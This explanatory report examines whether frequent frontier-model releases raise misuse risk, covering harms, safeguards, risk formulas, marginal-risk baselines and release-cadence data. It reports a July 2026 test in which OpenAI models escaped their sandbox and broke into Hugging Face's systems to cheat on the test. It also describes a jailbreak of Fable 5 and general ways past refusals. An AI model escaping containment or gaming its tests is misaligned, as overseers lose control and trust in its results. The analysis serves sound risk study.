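# Whether rapid release of frontier language models increases misuse risk

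## What misuse of frontier models means and which harms are cited

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same model can write prose and software, answer scientific questions and, once its developer connects it to other programs, browse the web or operate a computer. Most frontier models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are among the best-known families. The set of frontier models changes quickly, and GPT-4, which led the field in 2023, left it long ago. Developers now release stronger models every few weeks or months, and security agencies, researchers and the developers themselves worry that some people will use them to do serious harm.

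The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), in which over 100 experts review evidence published before December 2025, distinguishes the model from the AI system that customers use. The model turns inputs into outputs, and the system adds components such as a chat window and content filters. Several of the measures against misuse are part of the system, so someone who obtains only the model gets it without those measures.

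### What counts as a release

A release makes a model available to people outside the company that developed it. The most familiar form is a public product, such as a chatbot open to anyone with an account. Developers also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. They may limit either kind of access to organisations they have vetted. They may also publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it.

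Events in June 2026 show how these forms mix and how one model can have several release dates. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, while trusted organisations kept access to Claude Mythos, which Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes as the version without safeguards. Three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from both, reportedly because Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 series on 26 June only to a small group of partners, with wider access to follow.

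Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because it controlled access to the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, and the developer has no record of their use.

### Misuse and malfunction

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model by a person to cause harm. If a model gives a careless user wrong medical advice, or takes harmful actions nobody asked for, that is a malfunction rather than misuse.

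An incident in July 2026 looked like a cyberattack but counts as a malfunction, because no human wanted it to happen. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. If a criminal had told the same models to attack Hugging Face, the technical steps could have been identical, but the event would have been misuse, even if the criminal did little after giving the order.

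Such accidents are still indirect evidence about misuse, because a model that can break into a company unasked could presumably do it for an attacker if its safeguards did not prevent it. Such break-ins need not require advanced skills. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, and Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials.

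### The harms and who might cause them

A threat actor is the person or group who would do the harm. Novices, trained experts, criminal groups, terrorist groups and states have very different abilities and resources, so the same model can help one of them a great deal and another hardly at all. CSIS compares each harmful outcome to a gate at some height and each actor to someone on a partly built ladder, whose rungs are expertise, money, equipment, materials, staff and access. AI adds some rungs, but whether the actor reaches the gate depends as much on the rungs still missing as on the ones the model supplied. On this view, a model's skill is a dangerous capability only when it weakens a constraint that was already holding someone back.

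Biological and chemical weapons are the gravest of the harms usually cited. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of testing practice by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that developers' safety policies commonly describe the attacker as an individual or small group with a basic technical background. Such people lack scientific knowledge and the practical skill that usually comes only from laboratory experience. A terrorist group may have plenty of money and members but lack the same expertise. Models can give detailed instructions for obtaining and constructing pathogens and toxins, simplify procedures and troubleshoot failed steps. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Models don't supply the equipment, regulated materials or physical labour, and experts disagree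 about how much protection those barriers still give.

The risk is different for an expert with a laboratory. In work that CSIS describes, researchers used AI models trained on genomes to generate thousands of candidate designs for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and recovered 16 that worked. This required specialists, extensive screening, and specially adapted models rather than general-purpose chatbots, so it is weak evidence of what novices could do. It does suggest that AI can extend what a capable team, or an insider at a well-equipped institute, can already do. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of this pattern. A model cannot provide enriched uranium or centrifuges, but a state with a civilian nuclear industry might use one to fill gaps in its engineering knowledge.

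Cyberattacks need no materials, which is one reason AI has affected them sooner than attacks that do. An attacker has to find a target, discover a weakness in its software, write code to exploit it, keep access without detection and then steal, encrypt or destroy something. Novices lack the skill for most of this. Criminal groups often have the skill but not the staff to attack many victims at once, so they use models mainly as cheap labour. States have both, and Bengio and colleagues report that state-linked groups have used AI to analyse known vulnerabilities, evade detection and write code for hacking tools. Targets range from ordinary companies, which criminals hold to ransom, to critical infrastructure such as power, transport and public administration. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states the general expectation that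 hostile actors' goals will probably stay the same while their speed, scale and efficiency increase.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no reports of AI carrying out a real-world cyberattack from start to finish, a finding that looks dated since the Hugging Face break-in. Defenders can use the same AI abilities to find and repair weaknesses, so it is hard for developers to block attackers without also blocking defenders.

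Fraud is the everyday harm, committed by criminals who want to impersonate others at volume, perhaps in a language they write badly. Language models can write fluent, personal messages, and other AI tools can clone voices and fake video. In one study that Bengio and colleagues report, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. The FBI has warned of fraudsters who pose as FBI staff, approach people who have already lost money to a scam, and use AI-generated videos to look genuine. Much of this fraud doesn't require a model near the frontier, since many of the tools are free or cheap, so a new frontier model may change less here than in biology or hacking.

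States and political groups typically run influence campaigns. They lack an audience far more often than they lack writers. Models solve only the shortage of writers, and reaching readers tends to cost more than producing content. In an experiment with 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda moved opinion by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by humans. In another study, a tenfold increase in training compute raised persuasiveness by about 1.8 points. Bengio and colleagues, who cite both results, also note that developers who investigated AI-assisted campaigns found little sign that people shared the material widely.

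Help with violence includes explaining how to build a bomb from household goods, a common example in research on bypassing a model's refusals. A lone attacker or a small terrorist group without training might use the model in place of an instructor or fellow planner. Since they could also use manuals and search engines, the useful measure is how much better they do with the model than with other available tools, which researchers call uplift.

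### How official bodies described the danger in 2026

Official warnings focus mainly on cyberattacks. On 22 June the heads of six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) signed the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published by the US National Security Agency. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They argued that AI lowers the barriers for malicious actors, makes attacks faster and more complex, and shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. The statement urges company boards to patch software sooner, replace old systems and rehearse for breaches. It gives no figures and does not discuss how often developers release models, though it warns that rapid AI development can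 make assumptions about cyber risk outdated within months.

Martin reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, but that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had appeared. The same month, an FBI cyber official, Jason Bilnoski, told CyberScoop that both state and criminal attackers were making exponentially more use of AI. On 3 November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. His reason, as reported in Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, was that AI let attackers find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale, though it had not created new methods of attack. Experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC also expected AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure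 within two years.

Three weeks after that forecast, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Its staff blamed publicly available hacking frameworks, which attackers were running on cheap open-weight models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. They wrote that the attacks targeted no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. A rise in AI-assisted attacks does not necessarily mean a rise in attacks overall, and nothing in the NCSC's account identifies the newest models as the cause.

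The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning that attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, points out that the bureau did not name the attackers or the agencies they had targeted. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

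Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological or chemical weapons, though the tests had not shown such help. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, by October 2026 both developers, in their reports, and the risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes were treating a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern, which is not an estimate of how likely such an attack is.

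### Inherent risk, residual risk and safeguards

Inherent risk is the misuse risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place. The Frontier Model Forum calls inherent risk "pre-mitigation risk." In its guidance, it asks testers to check whether a low score reflects inability or a refusal to answer, since a model that declines to discuss a pathogen may still be capable of giving detailed information about it.

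The Fable 5 dispute was about residual risk, the risk that remains despite a model's safeguards. Amazon had found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to help with something its safeguards should block. A jailbreak raises residual risk but leaves the model's underlying abilities, and therefore its inherent risk, unchanged, so Anthropic's remedy was a better system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. The company had contested the scale of the problem, calling the jailbreak "narrow" and no more useful to attackers than other public models. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

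Developers have several main kinds of safeguard:

- Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.
- Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, including disguised ones.
- Classifiers are separate models that read requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous.
- Account monitoring looks for signs of malicious use and lets the developer cut off the customer.
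- Access limits reserve the most capable or least guarded versions for vetted users.

Users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, so developers combine these measures. Most of them are lost with open-weight models, because the developer cannot monitor users or close their accounts, and users can remove much of the refusal training. The residual risk is therefore much closer to the inherent risk.

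### Three separate questions

Whether rapid release increases misuse risk depends on three things that public argument often runs together.

1. Does each new model add dangerous capability? A higher version number does not settle it. OpenAI presented GPT-5.6 as three models, of which only the flagship, Sol, was more capable than the company's earlier releases. Any gain must also matter to some actor: a better explanation of a laboratory procedure is of little use to a person with no laboratory.

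2. Does the pace of release matter, apart from the level reached? Suppose two developers arrive at equally capable models in December, one by a single release and the other by six. If misuse depends only on the level, they end the year posing the same inherent risk. Pace has an effect of its own only if something else depends on the intervals, such as the time available to test a model or to patch the software it can attack. Warnings that capability is growing within months do not by themselves answer this.

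3. Do safeguards keep up? If they stop the same share of harmful attempts while the inherent risk grows, the residual risk grows with it. To hold it steady, safeguards have to improve as the models do, and one company's safeguards do nothing about a rival's model or about weights that anyone can download.

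## Why a new release could raise or lower misuse risk

Arguments about rapid release usually concern one step between a model and the harm someone does with it, so it is useful to write all the steps down. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the risk of an attack from four quantities: how many people attempt it, how often each of them tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The first two multiply to give the number of attempts. With one more factor for safeguards, the result is a simple formula:

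expected harm = attempts × chance of success with the model × damage per success × share of attempts that get past safeguards

Suppose criminals try to use a model for some fraud 1,000 times a year. Safeguards let through 10% of these attempts, 2% of those succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $2 million a year.

That figure overstates what the model contributes, because some of those attempts would have succeeded anyway. If the same fraud works 0.5% of the time without AI, the model adds only 1.5 percentage points to the chance of success and $1.5 million in harm. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the same approach to cyberattacks. It starts from a baseline in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI, then estimates the added risk when all of them use it fully.

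An attack's chance of success depends on the chance of success at each step. An attack with five steps, each of which works half the time, succeeds about 3% of the time. If a better model raises every step to 70%, the attack succeeds 17% of the time, more than five times as often. But if one step requires a laboratory the attacker doesn't have, and works 1% of the time, perfect help with the other four cannot raise the total above 1%. This is one reason Murray and colleagues object to developers' practice of setting thresholds for capability alone. Capability is only a source of risk, and benchmarks measure even capability imperfectly.

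### Pace and level in a worked example

If a dangerous capability doubles every 4.7 months inside the laboratories, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4.7) after *t* months. The 4.7-month figure is an estimated doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models can finish unaided. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in May 2026 that this length was doubling every few months.

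Suppose two developers start with equally capable models, improve them at this same rate, and always release their latest version. One releases every two months, so each of its models is about 1.34 times as capable as the one before. The other releases every eight months, so each of its models is about 3.25 times as capable as the one before. The table also shows how far the share of misuse attempts that get past safeguards must fall from 10% to keep harm constant, assuming that the chance of success rises in proportion to capability and that the number of attempts and the damage from each success stay the same.

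| Month | Public capability, release every 2 months | Share allowed past safeguards | Public capability, release every 8 months | Share allowed past safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.34 | 7.4% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 4 | 1.80 | 5.5% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 6 | 2.42 | 4.1% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 8 | 3.25 | 3.1% | 3.25 | 3.1% |

Both developers reach the same capability, but the public gets each advance after an average delay of one month under the fast schedule and four months under the slow one. Over the eight months, the fast developer's public models average 1.64 times the starting capability, while the slow developer's stay at the starting level. If harm were proportional to capability, the fast schedule would produce 64% more harm during those eight months. The fast developer also has four launches to test instead of one, though each is a much smaller jump in capability.

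By month eight, both developers need equally strong safeguards. The fast developer has to cut the share of misuse attempts that get through by about a quarter at every release, while the slow one has to cut it by 69% at once. If either leaves that share at 10%, harm rises to 3.25 times its starting level. If growth continues at this rate, keeping harm from rising requires cutting the share to 1.7% after a year and 0.29% after two years.

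All of this uses measured capability as a rough proxy for risk. A model that can finish hacking tasks twice as long does not make an attack twice as likely to succeed, and the chance of success cannot exceed 100%. Harm may also increase in steps. In CSIS's analogy of gates and ladders, extra capability might not help an attacker until it reaches a threshold that makes the attack feasible. If that threshold were twice the starting level, the laboratories would reach it after 4.7 months, the fast developer's customers in month six, and the slow developer's customers in month eight. The pace of release would then affect risk only during the two months between those releases.

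### Testing time and learning from small steps

A short interval between releases leaves less time to find holes in the safeguards, so more harmful attempts may get through. A round of tests that takes six weeks fills about 70% of a two-month cycle but only 17% of an eight-month one. Testing also requires more attempts as safeguards improve. If testers make 100 randomly chosen attempts and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3%, roughly what the example requires at month eight. To show that it is below 0.3%, they need about 1,000 failures in a row. Real attackers don't choose their attempts at random, so even 1,000 failures could make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

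Working out what a model can do also takes time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stricter protections, and it said that models near a threshold take longer to assess. It applied the stricter protections anyway. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as evidence of how hard such assessments are. The case also shows that a developer with little time can treat a model as if it had crossed the threshold and protect it accordingly. This leads to more refusals of legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August 2026 many cyber defenders were complaining of high refusal rates across frontier models.

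Releasing models in smaller steps may reduce testing only modestly. In principle, a small step should need less testing than a large one because earlier results still apply. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers not to rely on this, and to retest the affected parts whenever the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change materially. A new frontier model will usually change at least one of these.

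OpenAI makes the best-known argument for releasing models early and often, a practice it calls iterative deployment. Its *Language model safety and misuse* reported that two years of real-world use had taught the company things about abuse that it could not have learned otherwise. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt to it and regulate it. OpenAI had initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, out of concern about malicious uses. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes that approach as outsized caution and says that, if progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

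In the formula, this learning reduces the share that gets past safeguards, because the developer sees with each release how people try to misuse its models. It only works if the developer can see the misuse before the next release. That is possible for fraud, because fraudsters make many attempts and their victims complain, but not for rare catastrophes. An attack that happens on average once in ten years has about a 1.7% chance of occurring in any two-month interval and a 6.4% chance in any eight-month one, so on either schedule the developer would nearly always see no attack and be reassured. The case for learning by release is therefore weak for biological weapons, and a longer wait between releases doesn't fix that.

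Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, raised a different objection, about the burden of proof. In Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025), he argued that the company's account subtly tips it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A developer can favor releasing models in small steps and still require evidence of safety before each one.

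More recent experience at OpenAI supports learning from use, though not necessarily public use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed, during limited use by staff, in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It took this as support for iterative deployment. But the failures were unwanted actions by the model rather than misuse, and OpenAI learned from them before any wide release. A company that gave a model to small groups for months before selling it could learn much the same.

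### Time to adapt

Safeguards on the model are only one of the things that stand between a capability and the harm. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use "adaptation" for changes elsewhere in society that reduce the harm from a capability once it has spread. They divide these by the point at which they act, which matches the other factors in the formula. In their example, criminals use a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff:

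- Avoidance reduces the number of attempts. The company makes its staff's names and contact details harder to find.
- Defence reduces the chance of success. It trains staff to recognise such emails and limits how many of them can open sensitive files.
- Remedy reduces the damage. It keeps some false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot trust what is in the haul.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that society will need these measures even if the leading developers guard their models well, because some developers will release models without safeguards, small teams can cheaply remove safeguards from models whose weights they have, and thieves may steal weights.

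This reflects a view about how capabilities spread that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out formally. The paper treats a model's performance as a function of the money spent on computing power to train it. Better chips and algorithms then have two effects over time. The access effect is that any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first in the models of a few rich developers and then spread to many others. In terms of the formula, the performance effect mainly raises the chance of success and the possible damage,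 while the access effect raises the number of people able to try and makes it more likely that at least one developer has poor safeguards.

How much harm a new capability causes depends on what society does before it becomes widely available. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) calls this interval an adaptation buffer, a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do but most attackers cannot yet do it. Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Helping a novice engineer smallpox takes a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling, so controls would have to cover ever smaller computers and ever more people. Toner would use the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines.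 Toner would also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying open releases somewhat.

Faster release can raise or lower misuse risk. A well-guarded release may help start the buffer, because it lets outsiders see what is coming while most attackers still can't use it. A release with weak safeguards or downloadable weights ends the buffer for that model's capabilities. A leading developer that delays can extend the buffer only until someone else releases an equally capable model. In the example, if poorly guarded competing models followed five months behind, the slow developer's last three months of delay would have little effect.

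The time it takes to build defences also doesn't depend on release dates. If modernising the computers of a country's water companies takes a year, the capability in the example grows by a factor of 5.9 in that time, whether it reaches the public in two steps or six. The argument from adaptation is therefore mainly about how fast capability grows, and only partly about how often developers release models. Toner concedes that if AI advances very fast, the buffer may be too short and the plan may fail. Tse and colleagues, from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also consider the pace of adaptation in their test for open-weight models. Under this test, a release is unacceptable when the exposure it creates outpaces what society can absorb, so a model that is unacceptable now might be acceptable in a year.

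### Attackers and defenders

Defenders get the new models too. Cybersecurity is the easiest area in which to think about whether a release helps them more than it helps attackers, because both sides want to use the model to find weaknesses in software.

Attackers start with an advantage because they need only one unrepaired weakness to get in, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that defenders have better access to their own systems, can search them before an attacker does and can watch them for signs of a break-in. They conclude that automated searching for weaknesses need not favour attackers, on the stated assumptions that defenders continue to have the better tools and invest in using them, and that improving models do not drastically shift the balance.

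The misuse risk from a release depends heavily on whether defenders get the model before attackers do. Suppose a new model can find a certain weakness, and the software's owners need three months to repair it everywhere. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, attackers have three months to exploit the weakness. A one-month head start for defenders cuts that to two months, and a three-month head start cuts it to zero. The number of releases doesn't change this window, so a developer that launches every two months but always gives defenders the model first could do less harm than one that launches once a year to everybody at the same time.

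TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes OpenAI's April 2026 plan to give more permissive models to a wide range of vetted users, from government agencies to smaller infrastructure providers. According to Axios, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, only days after it delayed the stronger Astra because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in tests. Z.AI similarly had security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, before it widened access and finally published the weights.

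A head start helps defenders only if they can fix weaknesses as fast as they are found. CSIS reports that in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown weaknesses in real software but produced only 11 patches. This may favour small steps, because a jump of 3.25 times could expose many weaknesses at once, while four smaller jumps would spread the repair work over the same eight months. But the comparison changes if the slow developer uses its unreleased model to help defenders during those months, since delay otherwise has little protective value.

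Biology is less favourable to defenders. Pilz and colleagues warn that some domains, including biotechnology, may favour attack so heavily that even a superior model would not protect against misuse of a weaker one. A software company can send its customers a patch over the internet, but a vaccine requires trials, factories and people willing to take it, and better AI helps with only part of that.

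### The weakest model on the market

More releases can also mean more models in service at once, and an attacker needs only one that will help. Suppose five equally capable models from different companies each let through 10% of harmful attempts, and their weaknesses are unrelated. An attacker who tries all five will succeed about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). The gain is smaller if the same tricks work on all five. If one model lets through 60%, an attacker who knows this can simply use that one, and the other four companies' safeguards make little difference.

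Developers differ widely in how carefully they handle their models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, the weights of a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. The number of models available to attackers also depends on what happens to old ones. A developer that retires an old model when it releases a new one leaves that number unchanged, whereas published weights stay available permanently. Old models attract attackers only if they are still capable enough for what the attackers want, so frequent releases from one careful company need not give attackers much more choice.

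The weakest-model argument implies that if a capable and poorly guarded model is already available, another release adds little risk, because people who would misuse the new model can use the existing one. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this to be true. Bad actors have to know about the existing model. They have to be able to switch to it easily, which may not be the case if they have to run downloaded weights on their own machines. And the new model must not give them anything extra when they combine it with the old one. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths. A famous model with weaker safeguards could therefore increase misuse even if an equally dangerous but obscure model is already available.

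### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The argument that a release adds little risk when equivalent models already exist is about marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what existing technology already poses. Kapoor and colleagues developed the concept for open-weight models in 2024, comparing them with closed models and earlier technologies such as web search. Accurate information from a chatbot about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

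"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out a framework for assessing misuse risk. An analyst using it names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model, shows what the model adds, considers how easily defences could adjust, and states the remaining uncertainties. The paper applies this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds six incomplete. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased it.

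Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to two harms. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software weaknesses, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same ones, and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models for the purpose. They found the marginal risk already considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. The first judgment looks weaker now that the NCSC has reported attackers running hacking frameworks on cheap open-weight models. The framework has held up better than its early results, but Kapoor and colleagues did not offer it as a complete guide to release decisions. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

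Its main weakness in a period of rapid release is the baseline. A rule might permit any model whose inherent risk is at most 50% higher than that of the developer's previous model. If capability is the measure of that risk, the fast developer in the example adds 34% with each release and always passes. The slow developer adds 225% and fails, although it has reached the same level. A developer could therefore make the same progress look safe by splitting it into smaller releases. After two years of permitted releases, the fast developer's models would be 34 times as capable as at the start.

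*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already on the market. Under the second baseline, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up, and finds that developers use inconsistent baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one a "slippery slope".

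Percentage increases can also be confusing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. Similarly, each repeated 34% increase adds more harm than the last because it applies to a larger total.

The models already available are the right baseline for judging what difference it would make to withhold a particular model, but judging how dangerous the world has become requires a fixed baseline. Developers make a mistake when they use an answer to the first question as if it answered the second. Suppose three developers each independently have an 80% chance of causing some catastrophe. The total chance is 99.2%, and it would be 96% if one of them stopped. Each can therefore truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points, and none has a reason to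 stop. The online critique *Marginal risk is BS* attacks the concept of marginal risk for being used in this way to justify unacceptable risks. As a partial remedy, Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

### Competitive pressure

Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety policies as of October 2025, and that at least six of these policies referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a model with a High or Critical capability, OpenAI's two levels of dangerous capability, without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more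 protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy at the time made a similar allowance, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

This reasoning repeats the weakest-model argument, so it depends on the same doubtful conditions. It also requires a company to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have enough information to do this, and frequent releases leave less time to gather it. The people making each judgement would also benefit commercially from one of the answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every developer it assessed a score below 25% for stating, in terms outsiders can check, how much risk the developer accepts. This lack of clarity would make a gradual loosening hard to spot.

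These clauses permit companies to lower their safeguards, but they are not evidence that any company has done so. Williams and colleagues mention that companies also have a reason to keep safeguards high, since a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. Competition can also affect release dates without any change to a written policy. If rivals launch every two months, a company that spends an extra month on tests falls half a cycle behind. It falls further behind if rivals move faster, even if its managers would all prefer a slower pace. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies consider how they expect rivals to behave when they set their own limits, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would slow such a decline in safeguards, but the least careful developer would still determine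 how far the others could go.

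## The record of releases, testing time and delayed launches

Whether releases have sped up depends on which models count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes two common choices in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Analysts can count only the models that outperform every earlier one at release, or the main numbered versions from the largest developers, ignoring minor variants. Epoch AI also points out that frequent releases can look like fast progress on a chart even if capability grows no faster than before.

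### Have releases sped up?

Epoch AI lists model release dates since 2023 and scores each model on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. GPT-4 held the record on this index for 352 days from March 2023. Six models set new records in 2024, seven in 2025, and four between January and early August 2026, a rate of about seven a year. The average wait for a new record was 51 days in 2025 and 45 days in 2026, so records have become only slightly more frequent. Some were set by margins too small to mean much. For example, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, well inside the margin of error.

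Individual developers differ more. The table shows the average number of days each developer took to beat its own previous best model, using the same rule as before and Epoch AI's dates and scores. Each interval is counted in the year it ended, and Meta's two Llama 4 models, released a day apart, count as one.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 129 | 72 | 44 |
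| Anthropic | 147 | 80 | 49 |
| Google | 121 | 86 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 210 | 85 | 121 |
| xAI | – | 70 | 182 |
| Meta | 186 | 256 | 230 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic sped up their releases in both years. Google and DeepSeek sped up in 2025 and then slowed a little. xAI slowed, and Meta released no model better than Llama 4 from April 2025 to April 2026.

OpenAI's improvement is smaller than it looks, because the 2024 figure includes the 392 days it took to beat GPT-4. Without that interval, the average would be 63 days. The figures also leave out intervals that had not yet ended. By 2 August, Google had gone 164 days without a new best score. OpenAI had gone 101 days, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored just below GPT-5.5 Pro, an expensive variant of the previous version.

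Counting only OpenAI's numbered versions avoids the problem with variants. The intervals between releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, were 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77 and 56 days. OpenAI released them fastest between November 2025 and April 2026. The two intervals since then include launches that it delayed or staggered.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) reached a similar result in June by counting flagship models and major new versions. Anthropic's yearly release rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while Google, Meta and DeepSeek showed no steady acceleration. The count has at least one mistake. It shows no frontier release from Meta in the latest four quarters, but Meta had released Muse Spark in April.

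The pattern changed again in the autumn. By 6 October Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 5.5, at most 74 days after Opus 5. In *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), Artificial Analysis, which tests and compares models, links to its reports on GPT-6.2 Astra, dated 17 November, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, dated 18 November. The company described Google as continuing to accelerate its releases, though Neon was only slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon. Google's slow first half of 2026 is therefore a poor guide to its pace at the end of the year.

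Much of the impression of speed comes from the number of developers. xAI, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot all launched strong models between 8 and 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis found that six developers then had a model above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. Customers and attackers can get a new strong model more often even if no single company works faster.

Counts of all new models are much less reliable, because they depend on what the counter includes. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), compiled by software from an online release tracker, finds 21 releases by ten developers in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 in the first seven months of 2026, or about eight a month in 2026. The investor Tunguz's *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026) counts about 20 a month from major developers and finds no upward trend since November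 2025. Large advances, of three points or more on Artificial Analysis' index, came about every three and a half months.

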